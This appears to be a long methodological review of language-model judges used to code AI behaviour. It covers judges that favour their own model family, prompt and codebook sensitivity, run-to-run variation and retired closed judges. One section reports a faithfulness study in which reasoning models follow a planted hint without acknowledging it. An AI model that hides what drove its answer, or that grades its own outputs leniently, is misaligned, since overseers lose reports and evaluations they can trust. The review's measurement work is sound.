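The Qwen and Yi judges show identical bias when different judges' scores for the same family's answers are compared (down the columns). When each judge's scores are compared across families (along the rows), the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks neutral, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Across the four families, the row differences have a correlation of 0.95 with ability.

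The average column difference is 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). The other judges favour their own families at this family's expense, which inflates the difference by a factor of 4/3. Compared with a neutral judge, the extra support would be about five points.

Awuni and colleagues also added human verdicts on which answer was better, and the family effect didn't shrink. That check is fairly weak, because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. The judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Counting those pairs as ties protects the result from position bias but also dilutes any family preference, so the true effect may be larger than 6.7 points. According to Awuni and colleagues, Spiliopoulou and colleagues had already reported family bias in 2025 after adjusting for answer quality.

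### Yes-or-no criteria

The judging task in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is closer to coding behaviour. Twelve models from five families produced answers and then judged whether each answer met specific criteria, one criterion at a time. On two benchmarks, a program could check the verdicts. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has tests that computer code either passes or fails. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has criteria for medical conversations, many of them subjective, and the verdicts there were compared with the majority vote of five of the models.

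Pombal and colleagues measured the share of criteria an answer failed that the judge wrongly marked as met. For IFEval and LiveCodeBench, this is the judge's false-positive rate. HealthBench also includes criteria that describe faults, and for those they counted the faults that the judge overlooked. They then divided the rate on the judge's own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

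The table shows the largest models, plus Claude Haiku 4.5. The first figure in each cell is for the judge's own answers and the second for its relatives' answers.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47, 1.16 | 20.15, 11.91 | 1.54, 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30, 1.50 | 5.97, 8.95 | 1.00, 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98, 1.10 | 1.78, 1.62 | 0.93, 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15, 1.07 | 1.71, 1.70 | 0.90, 0.91 |
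| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30, 1.18 | 0.83, 1.18 | 1.12, 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12, 1.11 | 1.34, 1.20 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08, 1.03 | 1.03, 1.04 | 1.10, 1.10 |

A judge can evidently favour itself even when the criterion requires no interpretation. But only two of the twelve self-preference ratios on IFEval were clearly above 1, and six of the twelve judges had a ratio of 1 or less on HealthBench.

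GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench has a small effect on the final scores. As judge, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests it had failed and 1.9% of the tests other models had failed. Since it failed 337 of 5,685 tests, those false passes add just over two points to its pass rate. On HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly favoured its own answers on 8.3% of the relevant criteria and unrelated models' answers on 5.4%, a ratio of only 1.54. Its final score for itself was still 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, relative to how it scored the models in general. To judge how a ratio affects a measured gap, readers also need the underlying rates and the number of non-cases.

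GPT-5 was also the best of the twelve models at programming, so its mistakes might be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared it with each of three other strong models on tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failures, a difference too large for difficulty to explain.

The HealthBench results are less certain because the reference consisted of models, including one from each family. When Pombal and colleagues left the judge's own family out of the reference, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. Most other ratios hardly changed.

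The most encouraging result for coding is that self-preference on IFEval was much weaker when judges checked one answer against criteria than when they chose between two answers. Awuni and colleagues' 6.7 points come from choices between two answers, and Ansari and colleagues had judges rank eight answers at once, so both results may overstate self-preference in a coding study.

### Familiar text and shared mistakes

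One explanation for these preferences is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the probabilities are higher when the text resembles its own. Awuni and colleagues' judges gave tokens in their own family's answers a typical probability of 0.50, compared with 0.25 in other families' answers. If judges prefer text to which they assign higher probabilities, they will favour their relatives even if they don't recognise them.

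Awuni and colleagues tested how much familiarity could explain by adding it to a regression that predicted each judge's support. The coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. As they acknowledge, the regression can't establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Something else, such as similar training data, could make a relative's text both more predictable and more appealing. Predictable text may also be better in ways that merit support. And coefficients in this kind of regression can change size whenever a predictor is added, so the drop doesn't measure a share of family preference. A proper test would vary how predictable answers are while keeping their quality the same.

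Pombal and colleagues partly tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing judges' own answers with other models' answers that were about as predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, where the interval included 1. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to account for the preference in code, but little preference remained to explain on the other two benchmarks.

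Models may also favour their own work because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that models can recognise their own writing and that they favour it in tasks such as news summarisation. When Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each piece of code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for code they recognised as their own and 0.72 for their own code that they didn't recognise. But telling judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias in Ansari and colleagues' study, so knowing the author can't be the main cause there. A judge may also be more likely to say it wrote code that looks correct to it, in which case the apparent recognition would result from its favourable opinion.

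A reader's comment on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a forum post about the 2024 paper, gives a simpler explanation. To assess an answer, a judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the two answers. Two copies of one model are more likely to agree than two different models, including when they are wrong. This would fit GPT-5's results on code, since the faulty reasoning that produced a bug could also lead the judge to rate the code as working.

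In the flattery study, a judge model that shared a user's false belief would not flag a reply that agreed with it. A codebook that states the correct fact should prevent this, but it wouldn't stop the judge from overlooking familiar compliments. Whether the judge favours A's style or shares its mistakes matters for choosing a remedy, but makes no difference to the measured gap between A and B.

### Judges that favour other models

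Of the 20 models that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested as judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The judges compared pairs of answers that two other models had rated as almost equally good. The researchers counted how often each judge chose its own answer both when it came first and when it came second, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

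The baseline can't remove general preferences for a certain style or length, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a way to do so. It counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave a consistent verdict. It therefore corrects only for inconsistent verdicts, and a judge that prefers long answers but writes short ones would appear biased against itself. The answers in a pair may not be equally good either, since the two rating models disagreed by 0.54 points on average and the cut-off for "equal" was 0.25.

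Other results also suggest that the direction varies. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant average self-preference among ten judges, but the effect differed widely between judges. Researchers who use one judge can't assume that its bias is small because the average is near zero, since that judge may be far from the average in either direction.

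Researchers also cannot infer a judge's bias from an earlier study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured itself in Yang and colleagues' comparison but favoured itself on LiveCodeBench, with a ratio of 1.78. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, favoured itself in Ansari and colleagues' rankings. The tasks and methods differ too much to say how much of this variation comes from the model.

### From ratings of quality to codes for behaviour

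Even when every judge codes the same answers, a coding study has to account for how strict each judge is overall. Ranks and pairwise choices force every judge to distribute the same total, but a judge that codes answers singly can give any number of yeses. In Ansari and colleagues' table, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition, presumably because it gave everyone low scores.

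To remove strictness as well as quality, researchers need at least two judges and two compared models. Suppose a second judge, from B's company, codes the same flattery answers:

| | A's flattery rate | B's flattery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from A's company | 22% | 28% |
| Judge from B's company | 27% | 27% |

The first judge's rate is five points lower than the second's on A's answers and one point higher on B's. If the judges differed only in overall strictness, those differences would be the same. The six-point discrepancy could mean that the first judge favours A, that the second favours B, or some of each, and the judges' rates alone can't show which. Human coders found a rate of 20% for both models, so the first judge is the one distorting the gap between them.

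The closest real example is *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models respond to 500 prompts involving risks to children, such as a request for help gaining a child's trust. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as judges, and their combined scores determined whether each response was acceptable. The seven compared models had failure rates ranging from 2.3% to 58.0%.

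Krishna-Kumar and colleagues first checked whether individual judges gave lower failure rates to their own family than to others, and saw no strong pattern. This check compares models along a row, so real differences between the models could easily hide a family preference. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 decisions about five models, with separate terms for each judge's strictness and each model's tendency to fail, which serves the same purpose as the table above. The coefficient for a judge and a response from the same family was −0.350, so the odds of an "unacceptable" code were about 30% lower. If an unrelated judge rejected 30% of a model's responses, a related judge with the same strictness would reject about 23%.

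This evidence is probably weaker than the reported p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ suggests. Three judges coded each response, and the regression as described doesn't adjust for these repeated codings. The estimate also pools the three judges, so most of it could come from one of them.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues conclude that the effect doesn't substantially change how the models compare. That is fair for the largest differences. GPT-5.4's coefficient was 1.834 above Opus 4.6's, about five times the family effect of 0.35. But the coefficients for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 all lie between 0.92 and 1.03. A family effect of 0.35 could change the order of those three if Gemini were the only judge, but its scores had a weight of just 5% in the benchmark.

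If the effect were the same size in the flattery study, a judge from A's family would code about 21.5% of A's answers as flattery when an unrelated judge coded 28%. That is enough to produce the false six-point gap between A and B. The CAREBench figure may not apply to flattery, because its judges rated danger to children on a scale from 1 to 5 with a cut-off. But it does show that family preference can affect yes-or-no codes for behaviour as well as opinions about quality.

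The direction of the bias is harder to predict for behaviours that are neither good nor bad, such as asking the user a follow-up question, because favouring a relative doesn't clearly mean reporting the behaviour more or less often. The judge might miss the behaviour more often in text that resembles its own, or recognise it more readily. The quality studies can't show which, because they define favour as a higher rating.

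Precise codebook rules probably reduce self-preference somewhat. On IFEval, self-preference fell when Pombal and colleagues removed the criteria on which judges disagreed most. On HealthBench, however, criteria about communication quality were no more prone to self-preference than criteria about accuracy, so subjective criteria don't necessarily produce more bias.

Some studies avoid the problem by changing judges, as *KoAGE* did for the Claude family. But a gap between a Claude model and the others could then arise because one judge is stricter than the other.

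## Judges that read the same category differently

A judge can distort a comparison even if it applies the same standard to every model. In the flattery study, the judge wrongly flagged four of A's answers and ten of B's. Suppose all 14 open with a compliment and then correct the user's error. The human coders call an answer flattery only if it goes along with the false belief, whereas the judge counts any compliment. B's model more often compliments the user before correcting them, so the judge inflates B's flattery rate more than A's.

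The coders and the judge differ in strictness, meaning how much evidence they require before they assign a category. A stricter judge reports fewer instances of faults such as flattery, but also fewer instances of virtues such as admitting an outside influence, so it isn't always harsher on a model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the measurement term "severity" for strictness and gives each rater a single number for it. One number per judge is often not enough, because a stricter reading affects some of the compared models more than others.

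### Three ways to code an admission

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how large the effect can be. Young gave twelve open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint quoted a Stanford professor's opinion, which could lead the model to agree in order to flatter an authority. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young coded whether the written reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint.

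Three methods of detecting acknowledgements gave different rates. A keyword search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. A two-stage pipeline ran the same search, then passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case separately, found one in 69.7%.

The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet for each kind of hint.

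| Source of the hint | Both say yes | Only the pipeline says yes | Only Sonnet says yes | Both say no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Automated grading system | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 |

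For the professor hints, the counts suggest that nearly all the disagreement arose because Sonnet applied a stricter threshold than the pipeline. The pipeline accepted 97% of these cases and Sonnet accepted 54%. Kappa was only 0.06, but with rates that far apart it could not have exceeded 0.064. Sonnet accepted two of the 56 cases that the pipeline rejected, compared with about 30 expected if the codes had been unrelated. The metadata hints are different, because each classifier accepted many cases that the other rejected.

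Young gives a typical example from the professor hints. A model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as acknowledging the hint, but Sonnet doesn't, because the model presents the answer as the product of its own analysis. Young considers both readings defensible.

The stricter reading affected the models differently. On identical text, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 98.9% under the pipeline to 68.3% under Sonnet, dropping from first place to seventh, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from 71.9% to 81.0%, moving from ninth place to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so twelve models are too few to estimate how unstable such rankings usually are.

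Qwen's style probably explains its fall. The keyword search alone found a mention of the hint in 97.5% of its cases, but in the companion paper, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Sonnet accepted only 24.2% of Qwen's cases with a professor hint. Qwen seems to cite the professor and then present the conclusion as its own, so its rate depends heavily on whether a mention alone counts.

### A different judge or a different question?

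Young's design doesn't support the conclusion that Sonnet is a stricter judge than the panel, because the two classifiers applied different criteria. The pipeline accepted a case as soon as a keyword matched, whereas Sonnet was asked whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depended on it. Another model given Sonnet's prompt might have moved Qwen just as far down the ranking.

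*Lie to Me* reports that the panel received the same load-bearing prompt as Sonnet, so part of the data allows a more equal comparison. The panel received only the cases without a keyword match and rejected 1,791 of them. Sonnet accepted 722 of those, or 40%, so the judges often disagreed even with the same prompt. Sonnet was more lenient on these cases, but the comparison leaves out the cases that the panel accepted. The panel also received at most 4,000 characters of each model's reasoning, which may have cut off some admissions.

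Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which classifier was closer to the truth. Differences between classifiers also make rates from different studies hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 94.8% of cases according to the pipeline and 74.8% according to Sonnet. An earlier paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), reported 39%, but it used less explicit hints and possibly a different version of the model.

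### One judge, twelve prompts

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge fixed and changed only its instructions. Six models answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded each answer as harmful or not. Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. Each prompt asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, and was written with or without an expert persona for the judge. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

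| Compared model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Changing the judge's prompt, with the same answers and the same judge, changed DeepSeek's rate by 24.2 points and GPT-4.1's by about two. The gap between the two models was 10 points under one prompt and 32 under another.

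The ranking was more stable. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.89 across pairs of prompts. Six models form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that on average slightly less than one pair of models switched order between two prompts. DeepSeek was the most harmful model under every prompt, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed between prompts in 84% of Zhang's resamples. A change of prompt would therefore still leave DeepSeek ranked worst but would alter the size of its deficit.

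Most of the variation in a model's rate came from rewording the prompt, rather than from the persona or the choice of claim-by-claim or overall assessment. With the assessment method and persona setting held fixed, the three wordings changed a model's rate by up to 10.8 points on average, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 prompts. The third wording usually gave the highest rates. In the persona prompts, it called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". The job title can't fully explain the higher rates, because the third wording also raised most rates in the prompts without a persona.

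Zhang regards the wordings as equivalent in meaning, which is hard to guarantee. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating with language models, argues that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument rather than another prompt for the same one. Some of Zhang's wordings may have unintentionally changed the definition slightly.

The definition of harm fitted copyright requests badly. These made up a quarter of the set, and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category's moved by more than 5.4. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, which suits instructions for a weapon much better than a close paraphrase of a song. The definition did not make clear how to classify such cases, and small changes in prompt wording were apparently enough to change the judge's verdict. A rule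 about copyrighted text might remove much of the instability.

### Changing the judge and keeping the prompt

Zhang also tried three judge models, but gave them different prompts, so their harmful rates are not directly comparable. GLM-5, which handled all the third wordings, reported a rate of 14.2%, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2 on other prompts. Sonnet had also coded the same answers with all 12 prompts in the main experiment. Its rate there averaged about 17% on the four prompts that GLM-5 used and about 12% on MiniMax's four, so it found harm more often than either model when the prompts were the same.

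In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same prompt and answers. GPT-4o-mini had answered 300 requests that involved automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 coded most of the answers as unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly coded them as safe. Raw agreement on the English answers was 74%, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04.

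Haiku's reading isn't obviously wrong, but it would penalise a model that answers financial questions and not one that declines them. The other five judges might rate the same two models equally safe.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten judge models, each with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges saw 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered each one correctly. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and reasoning effort made almost no difference.

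The study's headline figure is a 56.1-point difference in leniency between judge models, where leniency is the share of a judge's errors that are false passes, not the share of all answers it passes. The effect on a measured rate is therefore much smaller, as shown by the published error counts for the two judges that differ most in leniency.

| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 95.6% |
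| Leniency (share of errors that are false passes) | 97.2% | 41.1% |
| False passes per 100 answers | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| False fails per 100 answers | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Error in the measured rate of correct answers | +5.6 points | −0.8 points |

Two judges with similar accuracy would report rates 6.4 points apart for the same answers. That difference is still as large as the false gap in the flattery study, and a reader could not detect it from either judge's accuracy.

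The findings are limited because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of the correct codes from the judges' own consensus and settled only 47 disputed items by hand. One model, a relative of Gemini 3.7 Flash, also wrote all the answers, so the study can't show whether a lenient judge helps some companies more than others. Vaugrante and Hagendorff note that a form of self-preference may explain some of Flash's leniency.

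Longer prompts made judges stricter about passing an answer. Average leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. The judges also reacted differently to the same text. DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors rose from 23 to 76, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 46 to 40. Some of the extra "errors" may be correct applications of a tougher standard, because the longest prompt included a rule that one critical error in the working makes an answer false even if the final result looks plausible.

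*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found the same pattern in a multilingual study. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between the two for another 5.6%. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore need testing again with another.

Researchers cannot always convert one judge's scores into another's by adding a constant. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score one another's answers from 1 to 10. The five models' average scores ranged from 7.87 to 8.02 when Qwen 2.5 7B was the judge, and from 5.99 to 8.68 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. These are quality scores, and self-preference may affect them, but if a judge barely distinguishes between models, adding a constant to its scores will not widen the gaps.

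### When the judge keeps its own definition

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, apply the definition in their prompt, as researchers usually assume. One dataset contained 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Professional annotators had recorded each request's topic and severity, so the team could work out its correct code under any new definition of "unsafe".

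When Alloula and colleagues removed the definition, the judges' accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points. They then tested two altered definitions. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for neutral information. More than 15% of the codes should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5% on average.

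Most of the judges coded every answer correctly when the definition said that only ball sports were unsafe, which is evidence against the explanation that they can't follow unusual instructions. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of the codes wrong when they applied this rule to content that really was unsafe.

In a second, more direct test of the label's effect, Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but called the categories "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many codes, though still fewer than they should have. The word "unsafe" evidently leads the judges to use a definition other than the one they are given, probably one they learned in safety training. Companies train their models on safety with particular care, so judges may follow a changed definition of flattery more readily,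 but this should not be assumed without a test.

These results make a high kappa weaker evidence that the judge follows the codebook. If the codebook matches the judge's own idea of the category, the judge will agree with the human coders whether it follows the codebook or not. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) makes this point about annotation in general. A model can rely on the definition, on what it associates with the category's name, or on the worked examples. When all three lead to the same code, ordinary accuracy can't show which one the model used. To find out, the paper attaches definitions to different labels and checks which the model follows.

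The researchers could run a small version of this in the flattery study with little effort, by reversing the rule about compliments that precede a correction and having the judge recode only those answers. If the codes hardly change, the judge is applying a built-in definition of flattery instead of the written one. Changing the category's name to "1" might then help.

### What a better codebook can repair

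Many differences in strictness come from gaps in the codebook. A decision rule can settle a known type of case, such as a compliment followed by a correction. Examples help most when one falls just inside the category and one just outside it, because an obvious case of flattery doesn't show the judge where flattery begins.

Splitting a broad category can remove disagreement between judges. Young's classifiers disagreed about whether a model "acknowledges" a hint. Separate codes for mentioning the hint and presenting it as a reason would have shown that Qwen nearly always mentions the hint but presents it as a reason much less often. "Flatters the user" could likewise be split into "praises the user" and "accepts the false belief".

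Narrow, observable categories do seem to produce more agreement. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues' judges coded English answers to requests about violence and similar harms, alpha was 0.90 for whether the answer was a refusal, 0.60 for whether it was safe and 0.03 for whether it was culturally sensitive. But a narrow category may not be the one researchers want to measure, and those who want to know whether an answer is safe can't simply count refusals.

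Comparing two models' mistakes can help locate a fault in the codebook. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a model wrongly coded 12 documents as claiming credit when they shared it. A Llama model gave the same wrong code to eight of them. Such overlap suggests a problem in the codebook or the reference labels, which were the same for both models. But the paper also found that models can fill a gap in the codebook differently, so a lack of overlap doesn't rule out a fault in the codebook.

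Agreement between a judge and human coders can't reveal that a rule is missing from the codebook they share. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates such a case with a codebook that doesn't exclude violent events from "protest". Neither a more accurate judge nor a correction based on the human labels would fix the resulting rate.

The judge may not follow even a complete codebook, as Alloula and colleagues found. Some answers will still be borderline, and the judge's interpretation will affect the results more for a model whose style produces many of them than for one that writes bluntly. Every new rule also changes what the study measures, so rates from before and after a revision aren't comparable unless the judge recodes the old answers.

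Young and Zhang both suggest reporting the range of results across several classifiers or prompts. For a comparison of A and B, the range of the gap between their rates is more useful than the range of each rate, because both rates can change a lot while the gap stays the same. But a range treats every prompt as equally good, including any that misstate the category. Checking the prompts against human codes for practice answers from each model can rule out the worst ones before the test.

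## What changes when the judge's weights are closed

Researchers can publish their codebook, the judge's prompt and every code their human coders assigned, but they can't publish a closed-weight judge. The fourth premise, that others can rerun the same judge the researchers checked, therefore depends on what the company does after the study ends.

A second team could recode the 4,000 flattery answers with the same codebook and prompt and still get different rates. The judge may give slightly different codes on each run, or the company may have changed the model behind the name. The company may also have retired the version the first team used, so the second team had to pick another. Researchers can partly protect themselves by using dated version names (gpt-4o-2024-08-06 instead of GPT-4o), repeating runs and storing outputs.

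| | Dated version name | Repeated runs | Stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | No help | Measure it and average much of it out | Show it, if the team kept several runs |
| Change behind a fixed name | Prevents a switch to a newer version, if the company honours the name | Reveal it, if new codes differ from old ones by more than the usual variation | Supply the old codes for comparison |
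| Retirement | No help | Impossible afterwards | Preserve the old codes, but can't code a new answer |

### Variation between runs

A language model usually draws each token at random according to its calculated probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three judges code the same material three times with identical settings. When the task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article, Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. All three judges have open weights, so this problem isn't limited to closed models. But Norman and colleagues found almost perfect consistency on MT-Bench with a smaller Qwen 3 model, so researchers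 need to measure the variation with their own judge and settings.

One remedy is to turn off the random draw, so that the judge always takes the most probable token. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this makes judges agree less with human labels, but balanced accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

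Users of closed judges often can't turn the randomness off completely. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, used GPT-4o mini as judge. The judge's scores varied even with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how random its output is. Some companies are now withdrawing the temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the latest version of its programming interface (API) rejects any request that includes a temperature, and Google deprecated the setting in July 2026.

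Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. These widths are small compared with the differences between good and bad models, but about as large as the typical difference between models ranked next to each other. Scores for the same item varied two to four times as much between three different judges as between repeated runs of GPT-4o mini.

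In a large coding study, most of the random variation averages out. Suppose one in ten of the flattery answers is so borderline that the judge's code is a coin toss. Model A's 2,000 answers then include 200 coin tosses, and the standard deviation of A's rate between runs is √(200 × 0.25) / 2,000, or 0.35 percentage points. For the gap between A and B it is 0.5 points, so chance variation between runs would practically never produce a six-point gap. This variation affects the human check more. With 20 coin tosses among the 200 checked answers, kappa would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs.

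### Changes behind a fixed name

Providers intend some model names to point to different models over time. In January 2026, Google pointed the name gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash, and in May it moved the name to Gemini 3.5 Flash. If researchers had used that name to code company A's answers in April and company B's in June, different models would have judged the two companies.

A name that looks specific can change its meaning too. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and the API, that made its answers more natural and less long-winded. The name stayed the same. OpenAI announced this update, but it has not always announced changes to ChatGPT, according to Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*

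The best-known evidence that versions of a model can differ sharply is a 2023 comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues report that performance on a test of whether numbers were prime differed by up to 60% between the two versions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out at the time that all the numbers in the test were prime, so a model could go from mostly right to mostly wrong just by changing its habitual answer. A change in a judge's strictness between versions would similarly affect a measured flattery rate.

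Using a dated version of a model doesn't hold constant everything that affects its codes. Michaelov and colleagues note that a closed service may add hidden instructions, filters and other components to the language model, and that the company can change these separately from the model. Hardware and numerical precision can also affect the output, and companies rarely disclose them.

Researchers can still test from outside whether the judge has changed by having it recode the same answers from time to time. In the coin-toss example, two runs of an unchanged judge would differ on about 10 of the 200 checked answers. If a run three months later differed on 25, chance would not explain it. This test only works if the team stored the earlier codes and knows how much the judge normally varies.

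### Retirement

Several models that recent studies used as judges have already been withdrawn or will be within weeks. The dates come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's release notes, the latest of which appear in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

| Judge | Used by | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Young | Retired on 15 June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Ansari and colleagues; Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026 |
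| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Do and colleagues; Pombal and colleagues | Retired on 30 November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Norman and colleagues | Requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Pombal and colleagues | Shuts down on 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Ashkinaze and colleagues | Shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | Dalerci and colleagues | Shuts down on 14 January 2027 |

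Anthropic's model retirement dates apply to the platforms it operates, and partners such as Amazon Bedrock set their own. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown. Another team can't depend on either option to rerun a judge years later.

Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail with an error message, while Google often redirects requests for a retired model to a newer one. Redirection is convenient for app developers but riskier for researchers. A team that reruns an old script with gemini-2.5-pro today may get 4,000 codes from Gemini 3.8 Flash and report them as a replication with the original judge.

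Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Google's models can become unavailable sooner. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began redirecting requests eight weeks later, less time than many journals take to review a paper.

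Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them "for ongoing and comparative studies". It has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but has set no date.

All the proprietary judges used in a study can become unavailable soon after it is published. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether six models, including two of Anthropic's own, treated opposing political views even-handedly. Its public code, *political-neutrality-eval*, names Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 as judges. Opus retired in August 2026 and Sonnet in November, and GPT-5 will follow on 11 December, thirteen months after publication. After that, anyone will still be able to read the judges' instructions, but nobody outside the companies will be able to run them on the original judges through the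 standard services.

### When a newer version takes over

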